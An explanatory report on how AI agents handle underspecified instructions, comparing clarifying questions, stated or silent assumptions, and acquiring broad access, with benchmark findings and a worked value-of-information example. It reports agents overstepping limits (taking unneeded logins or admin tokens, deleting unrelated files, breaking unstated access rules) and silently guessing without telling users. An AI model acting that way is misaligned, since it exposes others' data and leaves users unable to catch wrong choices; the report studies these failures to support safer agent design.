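# Asking clarifying questions or acquiring broad access when an agent's task is underspecified

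## What an underspecified task leaves the agent to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a company's own systems. A task is underspecified when its instruction omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants. The agent then has to settle that point before it can finish, and how it does so affects both whether the result is right and how much access it gains to other people's data and systems.

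For example, a manager might ask an agent to "Prepare last quarter's customer-loss figures". Four company systems might hold the right data. The sales system lists contracts that customers declined to renew, the billing system lists cancelled subscriptions, the support system holds requests to close accounts, and the product database shows who stopped logging in. They will probably give four different numbers. Suppose the agent starts with access to the manager's folder of past reports but not to any of the four systems. It can get a login for any of them by requesting one.

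The agent can ask the manager which system to use, and wait. It can look the answer up with the access it already has, since the previous quarter's report may list its source. It can pick a system, such as billing, and start work, either silently or with a note at the top that the figures include cancelled subscriptions. Or it can request logins for all four systems and work out later which it needed.

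Getting four logins only ensures that missing access will not hold up the work. The agent still does not know which number the manager wants, so it must ask, look it up or guess, or else hand over four sets of figures and leave the choice to the manager.

An agent can state an assumption in one line, which lets the manager spot a wrong choice. The manager has nothing to correct if the agent makes a silent assumption, acting on a guess about the user's meaning without saying so. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports from them. They sorted the responses into Ask, Assume (with the assumption stated) and Unaware (no sign that the agent had noticed a gap). Unaware was the most common response for all three agents. A reader cannot tell from the finished report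 alone whether the agent missed the gap or noticed it and didn't say so.

### The software around the model, and the scoring

Which of these responses are possible depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its context and tools, runs its actions and decides which of them need approval. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in six versions with something vague or missing. The effect of a harness depended on the model. On the incomplete versions, moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. A claim about how a model handles vague instructions therefore needs to specify the harness.

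An ask tool lets an agent send a question in the middle of a job and get the reply back as it would get a search result. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built such a tool for tests in which a second language model played the user. The simulated user had the complete original instruction, but it answered only questions about details the researchers had removed and left everything else to the agent's judgement. Without an ask tool, an agent can still stop and write its question as a final message, but an unattended run then ends with the work undone. In Huang and colleagues' runs, nobody answered any questions.

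A clarifying question, such as "Do you mean cancelled subscriptions?", requests missing information about the task. A request for approval, such as "May I log in to billing?", concerns an action the agent has already chosen, and the agent can't learn from a yes whether billing was the right system. Huang and colleagues count requests for information and for permission together, so their figures cannot be used directly as the ask rate, the share of runs with at least one clarifying question. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the value of information, meaning how much the expected result improves if the agent learns the fact before acting. That value has to outweigh the drawbacks that Pu and colleagues list, which are the interruption, the wait, and the user's declining trust in an agent that asks too much.

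The grader is whatever scores the agent's work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code, model and human graders. Some check the outcome, which is the state when the run ends, and others check the transcript, which records every step. For the manager's request, a check of the final table against billing data passes an agent that guessed billing, or one that took four logins and used one, but fails an agent that stopped to ask. The extra logins appear only in the transcript or the systems' access records. A grader that also deducts points for questions may make agents even more likely to take all four logins, though so far this is an argument and not an experimental result.

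Benchmark tests can also depend on details missing from the instructions. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found a task requiring a script without specifying where to save it. The tests check only one location, so an agent can follow the instructions fully and still fail.

### Missing facts and open readings

The manager's five-word request has two kinds of gaps. "Customer-loss" could mean the number of customers who left, the revenue that left with them, or conceivably the money the company lost on customers it kept. The request also doesn't indicate which system to get the data from. Pu and colleagues call the first kind semantic ambiguity and reserve "underspecification" for the second. Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" for both, and that wider sense suits an agent's situation better because either kind can lead the agent to the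 wrong system.

The evidence appears to conflict on whether ambiguous or missing information does more harm. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident and wrong assumptions; deleting the detail seemed to give them a better chance of noticing the gap. In *AM-Bench*, however, missing information did more damage. Agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one, and in 27.8% with ambiguous context and 19.4% with missing context. Much of the conflict over goals arises because agents that sensibly stopped to ask got no answer and so did not finish the task. Huang and colleagues also estimated success rates by giving each run that asked the average score of the same model and harness on the complete instruction. This reversed the order for goals, to 31.6% for ambiguous and 36.6% for missing,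 but missing context remained worse than ambiguous context. The estimate is generous to asking, because it assumes that the reply supplies everything the instruction lacked.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a query underspecified when its text and the available context together don't settle which actions the agent should take. If the company handbook says that customer-loss figures come from billing, and the harness puts the handbook into the model's context, then the manager's request isn't underspecified about which source to use.

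Pu and colleagues sort gaps by subject into four kinds, which they drew from how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks. The table gives one of their examples of each kind, and a gap of that kind in the manager's request.

| Kind of gap | What the agent does not know | Example | In the manager's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as done | "Write the summary": for whom, and how long? | One number, a table or a slide? |
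| Constraint | The rules, limits or thresholds to apply | "List top customers": top by what measure? | Does a customer who moved to a cheaper plan count as lost? |
| Input | Which data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and stored where? | Which of the four systems? |
| Context | The background that gives the words their meaning | "Send the report to the team": which team? | Does "quarter" follow the calendar or the company's financial year? |

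Huang and colleagues use three kinds, counting inputs as part of context, and define constraints more narrowly as rules about what the agent may do, which data it may open and whose approval it needs. When the instruction omitted these rules, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about as many as with the full instruction (77.0%), but no run counted as a success because every completed run broke an unstated rule. The zero success rate partly reflects the study's design, since the test environments put restricted tools within the agents' reach and the grader checked the unstated rules. It still suggests that agents seldom hold back when an instruction doesn't mention permissions.

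What real users leave out is harder to measure. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the first and last versions of questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample is small, and the researchers may have learned some of what they added only from the first answer, so asking them at the start would not have revealed it.

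### Access taken in case it is needed

Agents take more than they need for several reasons, so the fourth response to the manager's request needs a more precise description. This report uses the term "hedging acquisition" for obtaining access, credentials, data or other means beyond what the known task needs, because one possible reading of the task might need them. Three conditions must all hold.

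1. The means exceed what the known task needs. The known task is what the instruction and context commit the agent to at that moment, including reasonable steps to find out the rest.
2. Uncertainty about the task is the reason for taking them.
3. The agent takes them before it knows whether it will need them.

The four logins meet all three. If the manager had written "Compare the loss figures in all four systems", the job would have required those same logins. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that with agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts, the same action can be legitimate under one request and excessive under another.

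Reading a project folder is the easiest case. The agent opens the manager's folder and reads a dozen old reports, most of them irrelevant. It reads them because the task is unclear, and it doesn't yet know which will help, so the second and third conditions hold. The first fails, because the manager gave the agent this folder for the work and reading it is a reasonable way to find out what the task is. The verdict would change if the agent found a database password in one of the files and saved it in case it was useful later.

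Now suppose the agent requests an administrator token "to be safe". A token is data that a program presents to prove what it may do, and an administrator's token commonly allows changing and deleting records as well as reading them. No reading of the manager's request calls for deleting anything, so the token clearly gives the agent more access than it needs. But "to be safe" doesn't explain why the agent wants it. If the agent wants the token because it opens all four systems and the right one is unknown, this is the clearest case of hedging acquisition. If the agent wants it because an ordinary login has just failed, the agent was unsure about the login rather than the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this pattern as over-privileged tool selection, where an agent chooses or moves up to a more powerful tool although a weaker one would do, and reports that it is common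 and becomes more common after a tool fails temporarily.

The third case is a customer table that the agent copies and never uses. Non-use alone doesn't show why the agent copied it. The agent may have copied the names and addresses in case the manager wanted losses broken down by customer, which is hedging acquisition. Or it may have copied them to match account numbers in the billing export, then found that the export already had the names. That copy was wasted, but the agent had a definite use for it when it took it. Wu and colleagues test whether an action was unnecessary by removing it, running the task again, and checking whether the user still gets what the request called for. Their test would flag both copies because it measures need in hindsight, whereas hedging acquisition depends on what information the agent had at the time. For the same reason, a table copied just in case is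 still a hedge even if the manager later wants the breakdown.

This is separate from hedged wording, because an agent that writes "losses were probably around 4%" still has the same access as before.

Going beyond the task for other reasons is easier to confuse with it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that receive a harmless request and then delete unrelated files or rewrite configuration that the user never mentioned. Incomplete instructions also contribute to this behavior. Removing the statement of what the agent was allowed to touch raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1% on paired scenarios. But deleting a stale backup does not prepare the agent for any reading of the task, so the second condition fails. *FORTIS* (2026) reports that models also chose tools that reach across resources for requests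 about several targets, when repeated calls to a single-target tool would have been enough. An agent can make that mistake even when it knows exactly what the user wants.

### Least privilege when the job is not settled

Hedging acquisition conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists it among eight design principles for computer security, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Both reasons apply even when no one intends harm, and both carry over to an agent with three logins it doesn't need. The exposure cost of such access is the expected harm from leaks, misuse or mistaken commands.

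However, applying the principle requires knowing what the job is, and the manager's request has not yet settled that. The principle could be read as allowing the agent all the access that any plausible interpretation of the request would require, which means four logins, or only the access its next step requires, which at the start is the folder it already has. The second reading fits Saltzer and Schroeder's purpose much better, because under the first, the agent could claim more access when the instruction was vaguer.

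A company can enforce part of this by restricting which logins the agent can get. Within the permitted set, though, an agent can still pick a more powerful tool than the job needs, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out. The manager's agent can do this because all four logins are available on request and the company has no rule against taking all of them.

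## Finding out what is missing and who knows it

Before an agent can choose sensibly among asking, looking, guessing and requesting access, it has to work out what the instruction leaves open and who or what could settle it. It can do this in three steps.

1. List the readings of the instruction that the context still allows.
2. Check which readings call for different actions, and ignore any difference that changes nothing.
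3. For each difference that remains, work out where the deciding fact lies. It may be in the environment, meaning the documents and systems around the agent, or in the record of what this user did before. Only the user may know it. Or it may not exist yet, because the user hasn't decided.

The manager's request, "Prepare last quarter's customer-loss figures", has sixteen possible readings, because there are four possible systems, two meanings of "loss" (customers or revenue) and two meanings of "quarter" (calendar or financial). The second step removes many of them. If the company's financial year starts in January, both meanings of "quarter" cover the same dates. If the billing export lists both customers and revenue, the agent can include both in the table with almost no extra work. The choice of system still matters because it determines which login the agent needs first and which customers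 appear in the table.

The third step depends on the company and the manager. The table gives one way each answer could be true.

| Where the fact lies | In the manager's request | What would settle it | What four logins would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The company handbook defines a lost customer as a cancelled subscription | Reading the handbook | Nothing |
| User's history | The manager's last three reports all used billing data | Reading the folder the agent already has | Nothing |
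| Only the user | The figures are for the sales team this time, so the manager wants contracts that customers declined to renew | A question | Four sets of figures, but not the manager's choice |
| Nowhere yet | The manager hasn't decided whether a customer who moved to a cheaper plan counts as lost | A question or draft that prompts a decision | Data ready for either decision |

The situations in the second and third rows can occur together, and then the old reports point to the wrong system. History is evidence of what the user wants now, but the agent has to weigh it against anything that has changed. The situation in the last row is probably common too. Wen and colleagues point out that people often start a search without a clear idea of what they need, or without the specialist knowledge to express it. If the agent asks them a direct question, they may answer hastily, and a rough draft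 may help them more.

### When access can replace a question

Broad access can replace a question only if the agent can find the missing fact somewhere or a later step will reveal it. Even when the agent can find the fact, it rarely needs much access to do so. For example, the definition of a lost customer is in the handbook, which the agent can read without logging in to any of the four systems.

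The case for acquiring access early is stronger when the answer will arrive later. Suppose the manager is meeting the finance team this afternoon to agree on a definition, and each login takes a day to approve. An agent that requests all four logins in the morning could save most of a day. The time saved by this hedging acquisition has to be weighed against the exposure it creates.

Access can also show that a choice doesn't matter. If the billing and sales systems listed the same lost customers, the agent could use either. But it would have to open both to find this out, and systems that record different events will rarely agree.

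No amount of access reveals a preference that nobody has written down. An agent with all four logins might estimate which system the manager would prefer, but it would still be guessing. An agent that misjudges where to find a fact will therefore make one of two mistakes. It may keep collecting access to look up the manager's private preference without getting closer to the answer, or it may interrupt the manager to ask for a definition that is in the handbook.

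### Noticing the gap

An agent can't start the procedure if it doesn't check what the task is. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded runs, keeping the earlier actions and the current observation. The runs came from three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where an agent moves household objects; ScienceWorld, where it does simple science experiments; and WebShop, an online shop. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask a clarifying question instead of acting.

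OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. The other four models acted in 41.9% to 99.2% of responses, depending on the environment. In some responses, the models acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway. They generally acted more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in such situations, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure.

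These figures count a walk to a shelf the same as a purchase, so they don't measure harm, and few users send an instruction with no content. Still, the figures suggest that an agent in the middle of a job can carry on without a usable goal. Once the manager's agent has logged in to billing and found the export button, exporting looks like the natural next step even if billing is the wrong system. The agent should therefore check the possible readings of the request before it first logs in.

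Liu and colleagues think training may contribute. An agent that learns by imitating recorded runs can often predict the next action from the last few steps, without using the task description. They fine-tuned seven models on such runs and found that attention to the task description fell overall during training, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, so they also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated the wrong action more often later in training.

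Ordinary instructions leave smaller gaps. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on data-science tasks in which the agent trains a model and submits its predictions. In 51 tasks they hid which column of a table the agent should predict by renaming the true column `val_1` or `val_2` and giving the other name to a decoy with the same values in a different order. They also adjusted the decoy to be about as easy to predict as the true column, though the match wasn't close in every task. In 61 other tasks they removed the scoring measure, so the agent couldn't tell, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

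When it was unclear which column to predict, the agents submitted predictions for an unintended target in 39% to 63% of runs. The error rate alone is a poor measure of their judgement, because an agent that picks one of two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time. A better measure is whether they told the user about the choice. In 64% of its audited runs, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned in its reasoning or code that the column was unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 42%, GPT-5.4 in 30% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. But at most 4% of any agent's final answers presented the choice as an assumption the user could change. The agents had no ask tool in these runs, but they could have stated the assumption in their answers.

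Agents hardly ever noticed the missing scoring measure. None of the five mentioned it explicitly, and only Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it, in 9% of runs. An agent can see two unlabelled columns in the data, but nothing it reads shows that a measure is missing. The manager's request is closer to the missing measure, since nothing in its five words indicates that four systems exist.

An agent can also notice a gap and fill it with an unsupported interpretation. In a task about bicycle rentals, one column held the total number of rentals and the other was a decoy. Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns held rentals by casual and registered customers, and predicted their sum.

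Stoisser and colleagues then let each agent ask one question of under 50 words before it started modelling, and a second language model that had the answer replied truthfully. The share of runs that used the intended column rose from 43% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27% to 71% for GPT-5.4. Real users are less reliable and less available, so these gains are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. They still show that the missing fact caused much of the loss.

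The agents were much worse at recognising when they needed to ask. Under a prompt that encouraged asking, GPT-5.4 asked about the scoring in every task that left it out, but also in 87% of the complete versions. Under a prompt that discouraged asking, it asked in neither version. Under the same discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about the hidden columns in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and in none of the complete ones. So some models can detect some kinds of gap well, but that skill doesn't carry over to every kind.

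The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested most often showed no sign of noticing a gap in the question. But in three of the four kinds of incomplete question, runs in which an agent stated an assumption lost more answer quality than runs in which it noticed nothing, though this may not be because stating assumptions does damage. The researchers suggest that agents could often fill the gaps they missed by guessing, while the gaps they noticed left more doubt about what the user wanted.

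A reader can't catch the problem by checking the sources either, because a report can be accurate throughout and still answer a different question from the one the user meant. Wen and colleagues found that when questions were incomplete, agents' answers covered less of what the user needed, but the cited documents supported their claims about as well as when the questions were complete.

### Telling what to look up from what to ask

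Noticing a gap helps only if the agent then turns to the right source. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone that has 26 apps and a record of 3,051 past events in the life of one invented person. The agent received the whole record and could question a simulated user, who answered only what it asked. For every detail missing from a task, the researchers decided in advance whether the record contained it or only the user knew it.

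In one task, the agent has to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. Past reservations show which restaurant that is, but not the time or the number of guests, which depend on the occasion. Where possible, the researchers chose answers that differed from the app's default settings, so that an agent was unlikely to succeed by leaving the defaults unchanged.

The agent's questions were scored on recall and precision. Recall is the share of facts known only to the user that the agent asked for. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that asked for a new fact of this kind. Suppose an agent asks which restaurant and how many guests, but not what time, and the record already answers one of its two questions. It scores 50% on both measures, because it asked for one of the two facts that only the user had, and only one of its two requests was for such a fact.

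Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall of the seven agents, at 44.3%, while the other six scored between about 11% and 26%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so although the agents asked for too little, 23% to 40% of their requests were for things they could have looked up, had already asked or didn't need. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks.

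Agents got more of the facts that only the user knew right than they asked about. Kimi K3 asked for 15.9% of these facts but satisfied 39.3% of the scoring criteria that depended on them. The gap suggests that agents often guessed correctly, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because Ning and colleagues averaged them differently.

The researchers also read failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and classified the mistakes. In a "silent default", the agent never treats the missing detail as a decision. For example, an agent asked to book a round trip without dates left the app's pre-filled dates in place. In a "silent guess", the agent recognises the decision but makes it without consulting the user. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, then convinced itself to guess. The two mistakes need different remedies because a silent default happens when the agent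 fails to list the possible readings, while a silent guess usually happens when it fails to see that the record can't settle the matter. Agents made similar mistakes with facts that were in the record, either by not looking for them or by drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

In one experiment, telling two models to carry out the diagnosis first made them much better at finding gaps and raised their task success, but didn't make them better at judging which gaps needed the user. They had to examine the task and the record, identify what the record couldn't settle, and ask about it before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and its task success from 39.2% to 53.8%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Qwen3.8-27B improved less, from 21.2% to 69.0% in recall and from 26.2% to 35.4% in success, and its precision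 fell from 70.6% to 60.9%.

More information didn't fix that judgement. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 past events most relevant to each task, its score on details in the record rose from 35% to 63%, and giving it the full record didn't raise the score further. Its score on details that only the user knew barely changed, as expected, since the researchers had kept those details out of the record. But its recall fell from 33.6% with no record to 21.2% with the full one. With the extra material, the agent dropped some needless questions but also some it should have asked. This is a reason for the manager's agent to be cautious about reading widely before asking, because a folder of old reports can make the choice of billing look settled.

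By contrast, agents asked more questions when they met a visible obstacle. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as they did on average, though this result rests on 13 tasks. It fits the difference in *Ambig-DS* between unlabelled columns and a missing measure. In both tests, agents responded better to something they ran into than to something that was absent.

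The test has only one invented person, and every missing fact has a definite answer and a known source. In real tasks, the user hasn't decided some details and the source of others is unclear, so agents may well do worse at this step.

### Extra searching

Agents often do more work when they are unsure, but the extra work is not necessarily access taken just in case. *AM-Bench* provides the largest set of measurements, from 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues adapted 28 of its tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, a test that compares harnesses. With complete instructions, the average run used 106,900 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Averages for the six incomplete versions ranged from 119,500 to 181,100 tokens. Runs with ambiguous context used the most, about 69% more than runs with complete instructions.

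Higher token counts indicate more work but not its purpose. Reading, reasoning, retrying a failed command and comparing two files all use tokens, and an agent can do all of them with the access it already has. The median run used fewer tokens when the goal was missing (58,400) than when the instructions were complete (74,300), so a minority of very long runs raised the average.

Records of tool calls bear more directly on the question, but Huang and colleagues give detailed counts for only one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It opened a source that the researchers had added as a distraction in 1.2% of runs with complete instructions and 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context. Much of this may be sensible diagnosis, because an agent that doesn't know which source is right has to look at some of the candidates. Reasonable steps to find out what the task is don't count as hedging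 acquisition.

Calls to restricted tools rose even more sharply, from 0.7% of runs to 99.3%, when the instruction left out the rules on access. But in the meeting-scheduling task published as an example, the incomplete instruction also told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seemed useful, and the tool descriptions no longer warned that this material was private. An agent that opened it was roughly following its instructions, not necessarily collecting whatever it could reach. The increase therefore doesn't show whether agents made these calls because they were unsure about the task.

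When Wen and colleagues removed all the important details from a question, all three research agents retrieved more documents that they hadn't seen earlier in the run. But their later search terms drew no more on those documents, and two of the agents drew on them significantly less. A smaller share of the search terms came from the user's question, and in most cases a larger share had no traceable source, which the researchers attribute to what the models had learned in training. One would expect agents to find more documents without using more of them when the missing fact is what the user meant, since no published document contains it. However, these agents were searching literature and gained no new permissions.

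### Testing whether a gap matters

Someone who builds a test by deleting part of an instruction can't assume that the deletion matters. The agent may be able to infer the missing detail, or the shorter instruction may be a complete but different task.

A first check can be done without running the task. Stoisser and colleagues kept a task only if it had at least two reasonable readings, those readings were still reasonable given both the instruction and the data, choosing between them changed something a competent person would do, and the edit did not change the rest of the task. They rejected 37 of the 149 tasks they screened, some for other reasons such as size. It was hard to judge whether the choice changed anything. Three language models that repeated the check agreed with the final human decision on this point in 71% to 80% of cases.

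Pu and colleagues answer the question by running the agent. They start with tasks that agents do reasonably well when the instruction is complete, because otherwise they couldn't attribute a failure to the missing detail. Then they remove a detail, run the agent several times, and record which of the task's checkpoints each run passed, which is its end state. The class depends on how many runs succeed and whether their end states differ.

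| Result of the repeated runs | Class | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No run succeeds | Outcome-critical | The agent can't do the task without the detail |
| At least one run succeeds, but end states differ | Divergent | The agent settles the gap differently from run to run |
| Every run succeeds with the same end state | Benign | The agent reliably infers the detail |

When every run fails in the same way, the shortened instruction may have become a different task. If someone shortens "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users", every run will return the full list and fail the original test, even though the agent followed the new instruction. Pu and colleagues use a language model to spot such cases, which they classify as new tasks and remove. Of 233 shortened instructions for office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The researchers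 favoured removing details that looked both important and hard to guess, so the low number of benign cases doesn't mean that agents can seldom fill gaps.

Suppose a tester knows that the manager wants billing data and runs the request ten times. If the agent never uses billing data, the gap is outcome-critical. If it uses billing data in six runs and the product database in four, the gap is divergent. If it opens the old reports each time and finds billing mentioned in them, the gap is benign.

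Too few runs can misclassify a gap. An agent that picks the right system one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which makes a divergent gap look outcome-critical. The chance of failing all ten of ten runs is about 11%. Consistent success can also mislead, because a model that always picks billing by default will pass every run in a company that uses billing. Varying the right answer between otherwise similar tasks reveals that default. Stoisser and colleagues did this by randomising the names, so that `val_1` was the true column in 31 tasks and `val_2` in 20.

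The class also depends on what the agent can access. The same request may be benign for an agent with the manager's folder and divergent for one without it. A tester can find out where the deciding fact lies by adding one source at a time. If adding the old reports turns failures into successes, the fact was in the user's history. If only a simulated user's answer does, as it did for some of the failures in Pu and colleagues' tests, the agent needed to ask. If the answer helps and extra logins don't, those logins could not have replaced the question.

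## Comparing a question with a guess, a search and broad access

An agent that knows which gap matters and where the answer might lie still has to decide whether the answer is worth getting. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, a question is worth asking when the value of information is greater than the burden of asking.

### The rule for asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this test out for language-model agents. The agent starts with a list of things the user might mean and a probability for each. It scores every action it could take by averaging the action's worth over those meanings, and the best score is the value of acting now:

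V(now) = max over actions a of Σ p(θ) × U(a, θ)

Here θ is a possible meaning, p(θ) is its probability, and U(a, θ) is the worth of action a if the user meant θ. To value a question, the agent goes through the possible replies. Each reply y would change the probabilities and perhaps the best action, so the agent works out the best score for each reply and averages those scores:

V(ask) = Σ p(y) × V(now, given y)

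The value of information is V(ask) − V(now), and the agent should ask when this exceeds c, the harm done by asking. The simplest way to set c is to add up the harm from interruption, delay and lost trust. Pu and colleagues list these harms but leave weighing them against the value of the answer to future work.

A question has value only if the agent might act differently depending on the reply. If every reply would lead to the same action, V(ask) equals V(now) and asking isn't worth any cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a reply may also matter by changing what the agent is authorised to do, and that a question with no information value may still be polite or strengthen a working relationship. Because the agent may still make mistakes after it gets an answer, *CATWAY* (2026), which applies the same rule to robots, counts the expected cost of the second decision against the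 value of asking.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out this idea in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, because one of two equally unlikely events could ruin a person while the other hardly mattered.

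Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28. He then imagines a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the two numbers. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, and knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can bid just below it.

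An agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of will often ask the wrong thing. The manager's agent may be unsure what "quarter" means, for example, but the answer is useless if both meanings cover the same dates. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty.

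Unlike a clairvoyant, real informants can be wrong, so the value of clairvoyance is the most any enquiry about a fact can be worth. This limit applies whether the agent asks the manager, reads old reports or opens four systems to find out which one is right. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) bases its account of when people ask on a closely related quantity, expected regret, which is how much worse someone expects to do by acting now than with full knowledge.

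Facts can also be worth more together than separately. In Howard's example, knowing both numbers is worth 29/96 to the company, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96. The difference is much larger when a task fails unless the agent gets everything right. Suppose an agent needs two unrelated facts and each has two equally likely answers. Guessing both succeeds 25% of the time, learning one raises this to 50%, and learning both raises it to 100%. If success is worth 1, one answer alone is worth 0.25 and the pair is worth 0.75. If each question subtracts 0.30, an agent that judges the questions one at a time will ask neither, although asking both would subtract only 0.60. An agent that looks one question ahead, as in Dong and colleagues' method, can make this mistake. Putting related questions in one message helps to avoid it and probably disrupts the user less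 than asking them separately.

### Four responses to the manager's request

The manager's request for customer-loss figures shows how the comparison works. The numbers are invented and come from no study.

- The right system is billing with probability 0.4, sales with 0.3, the product database with 0.2 and support with 0.1.
- The right figures are worth 1 to the manager. Wrong or missing figures are worth 0.
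- Each login costs 0.01 in effort, and each login after the first has an exposure cost of 0.10.
- A question costs 0.05 in interruption, delay and lost trust. It brings a usable answer 95% of the time, and otherwise the task fails.

An agent that collects logins also needs a way to recognise the right system. Suppose the old reports give an earlier quarter's total without naming its source. The agent can then check which system reproduces that total, and with all four logins it delivers the right figures 85% of the time.

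The agent could instead request one login at a time, starting with the most likely system and stopping when it reaches the right one. It would need two logins on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2). It also succeeds 85% of the time. Its failures come from misreading the right system after reaching it, so they don't add logins. Each request after the first adds a delay penalty of 0.05.

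| Response | Chance of success | Effort of logins | Interruption or delay | Value before exposure | Exposure cost | Value after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess billing | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Ask, then take one login | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| One login at a time | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| All four logins at once | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

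Asking is the best response. It should be compared with the best plan that doesn't involve asking, which here is to request one login at a time, and it gains 0.21 over that plan. If the agent's only alternative were to guess, asking would gain 0.50, because the answer would be worth 0.55 (0.94 − 0.39) and asking would subtract 0.05. Methods that compare asking only with acting on the best guess will therefore overrate questions whenever the agent could find the answer itself.

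Taking all four logins ranks second when exposure isn't counted and third when it is. A grader that ignores exposure would therefore score taking all four at once higher than taking them one at a time, even if it took no points off for questions.

The example slightly favours the guess, because it assumes that the guess always succeeds if billing is right and counts no exposure from a billing login that turns out to be useless. Correcting either assumption would make the guess look even worse.

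### How the answer changes with the inputs

Suppose the company issues read-only logins that expire after an hour, and this cuts the exposure penalty from 0.10 to 0.01 for each extra login. Taking all four at once is worth 0.78, and taking them one at a time 0.77. Asking is worth 0.94 minus the penalty for the interruption, so it is the best option only if that penalty is below 0.16. With the original exposure penalty, the limit is 0.26.

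The penalty for an interruption could easily be 0.20 if the manager is presenting to a client. The agent should then still ask if the exposure is 0.10 per extra login, but take the logins if it is 0.01.

Whether an agent should take one login at a time or all four at once depends on exposure and delay. With a delay penalty of 0.05 per later request, taking all four is better only if the exposure penalty is below 0.015 per extra login. With an exposure penalty of 0.10, taking all four is better only if the delay penalty is above 0.22 per later request, as it might be if every approval takes a day and the report is due tomorrow. In the original example, an agent working overnight with nobody to answer it still does best by taking one login at a time, so having nobody to ask isn't by itself a good reason to take all four.

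Broad access does much worse if the missing fact is a private preference that no login can reveal. Suppose an agent with all four logins then succeeds only 30% of the time. Its result is worth 0.26 before exposure and −0.04 after, compared with 0.39 for the guess. The agent may succeed less often than the guess's 40% because four plausible sets of figures give it more reasons to abandon its best guess. An ideal agent would ignore the extra data and stay with billing, but the three useless logins would still reduce its result to 0.36 before exposure. The question is still worth 0.89, since the manager knows their own preference.

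### When a guess is good enough

Guessing is better than asking if the agent is already fairly sure. If billing is the right choice with probability p, guessing is worth p − 0.01, which exceeds the question's 0.89 when p is above 0.90.

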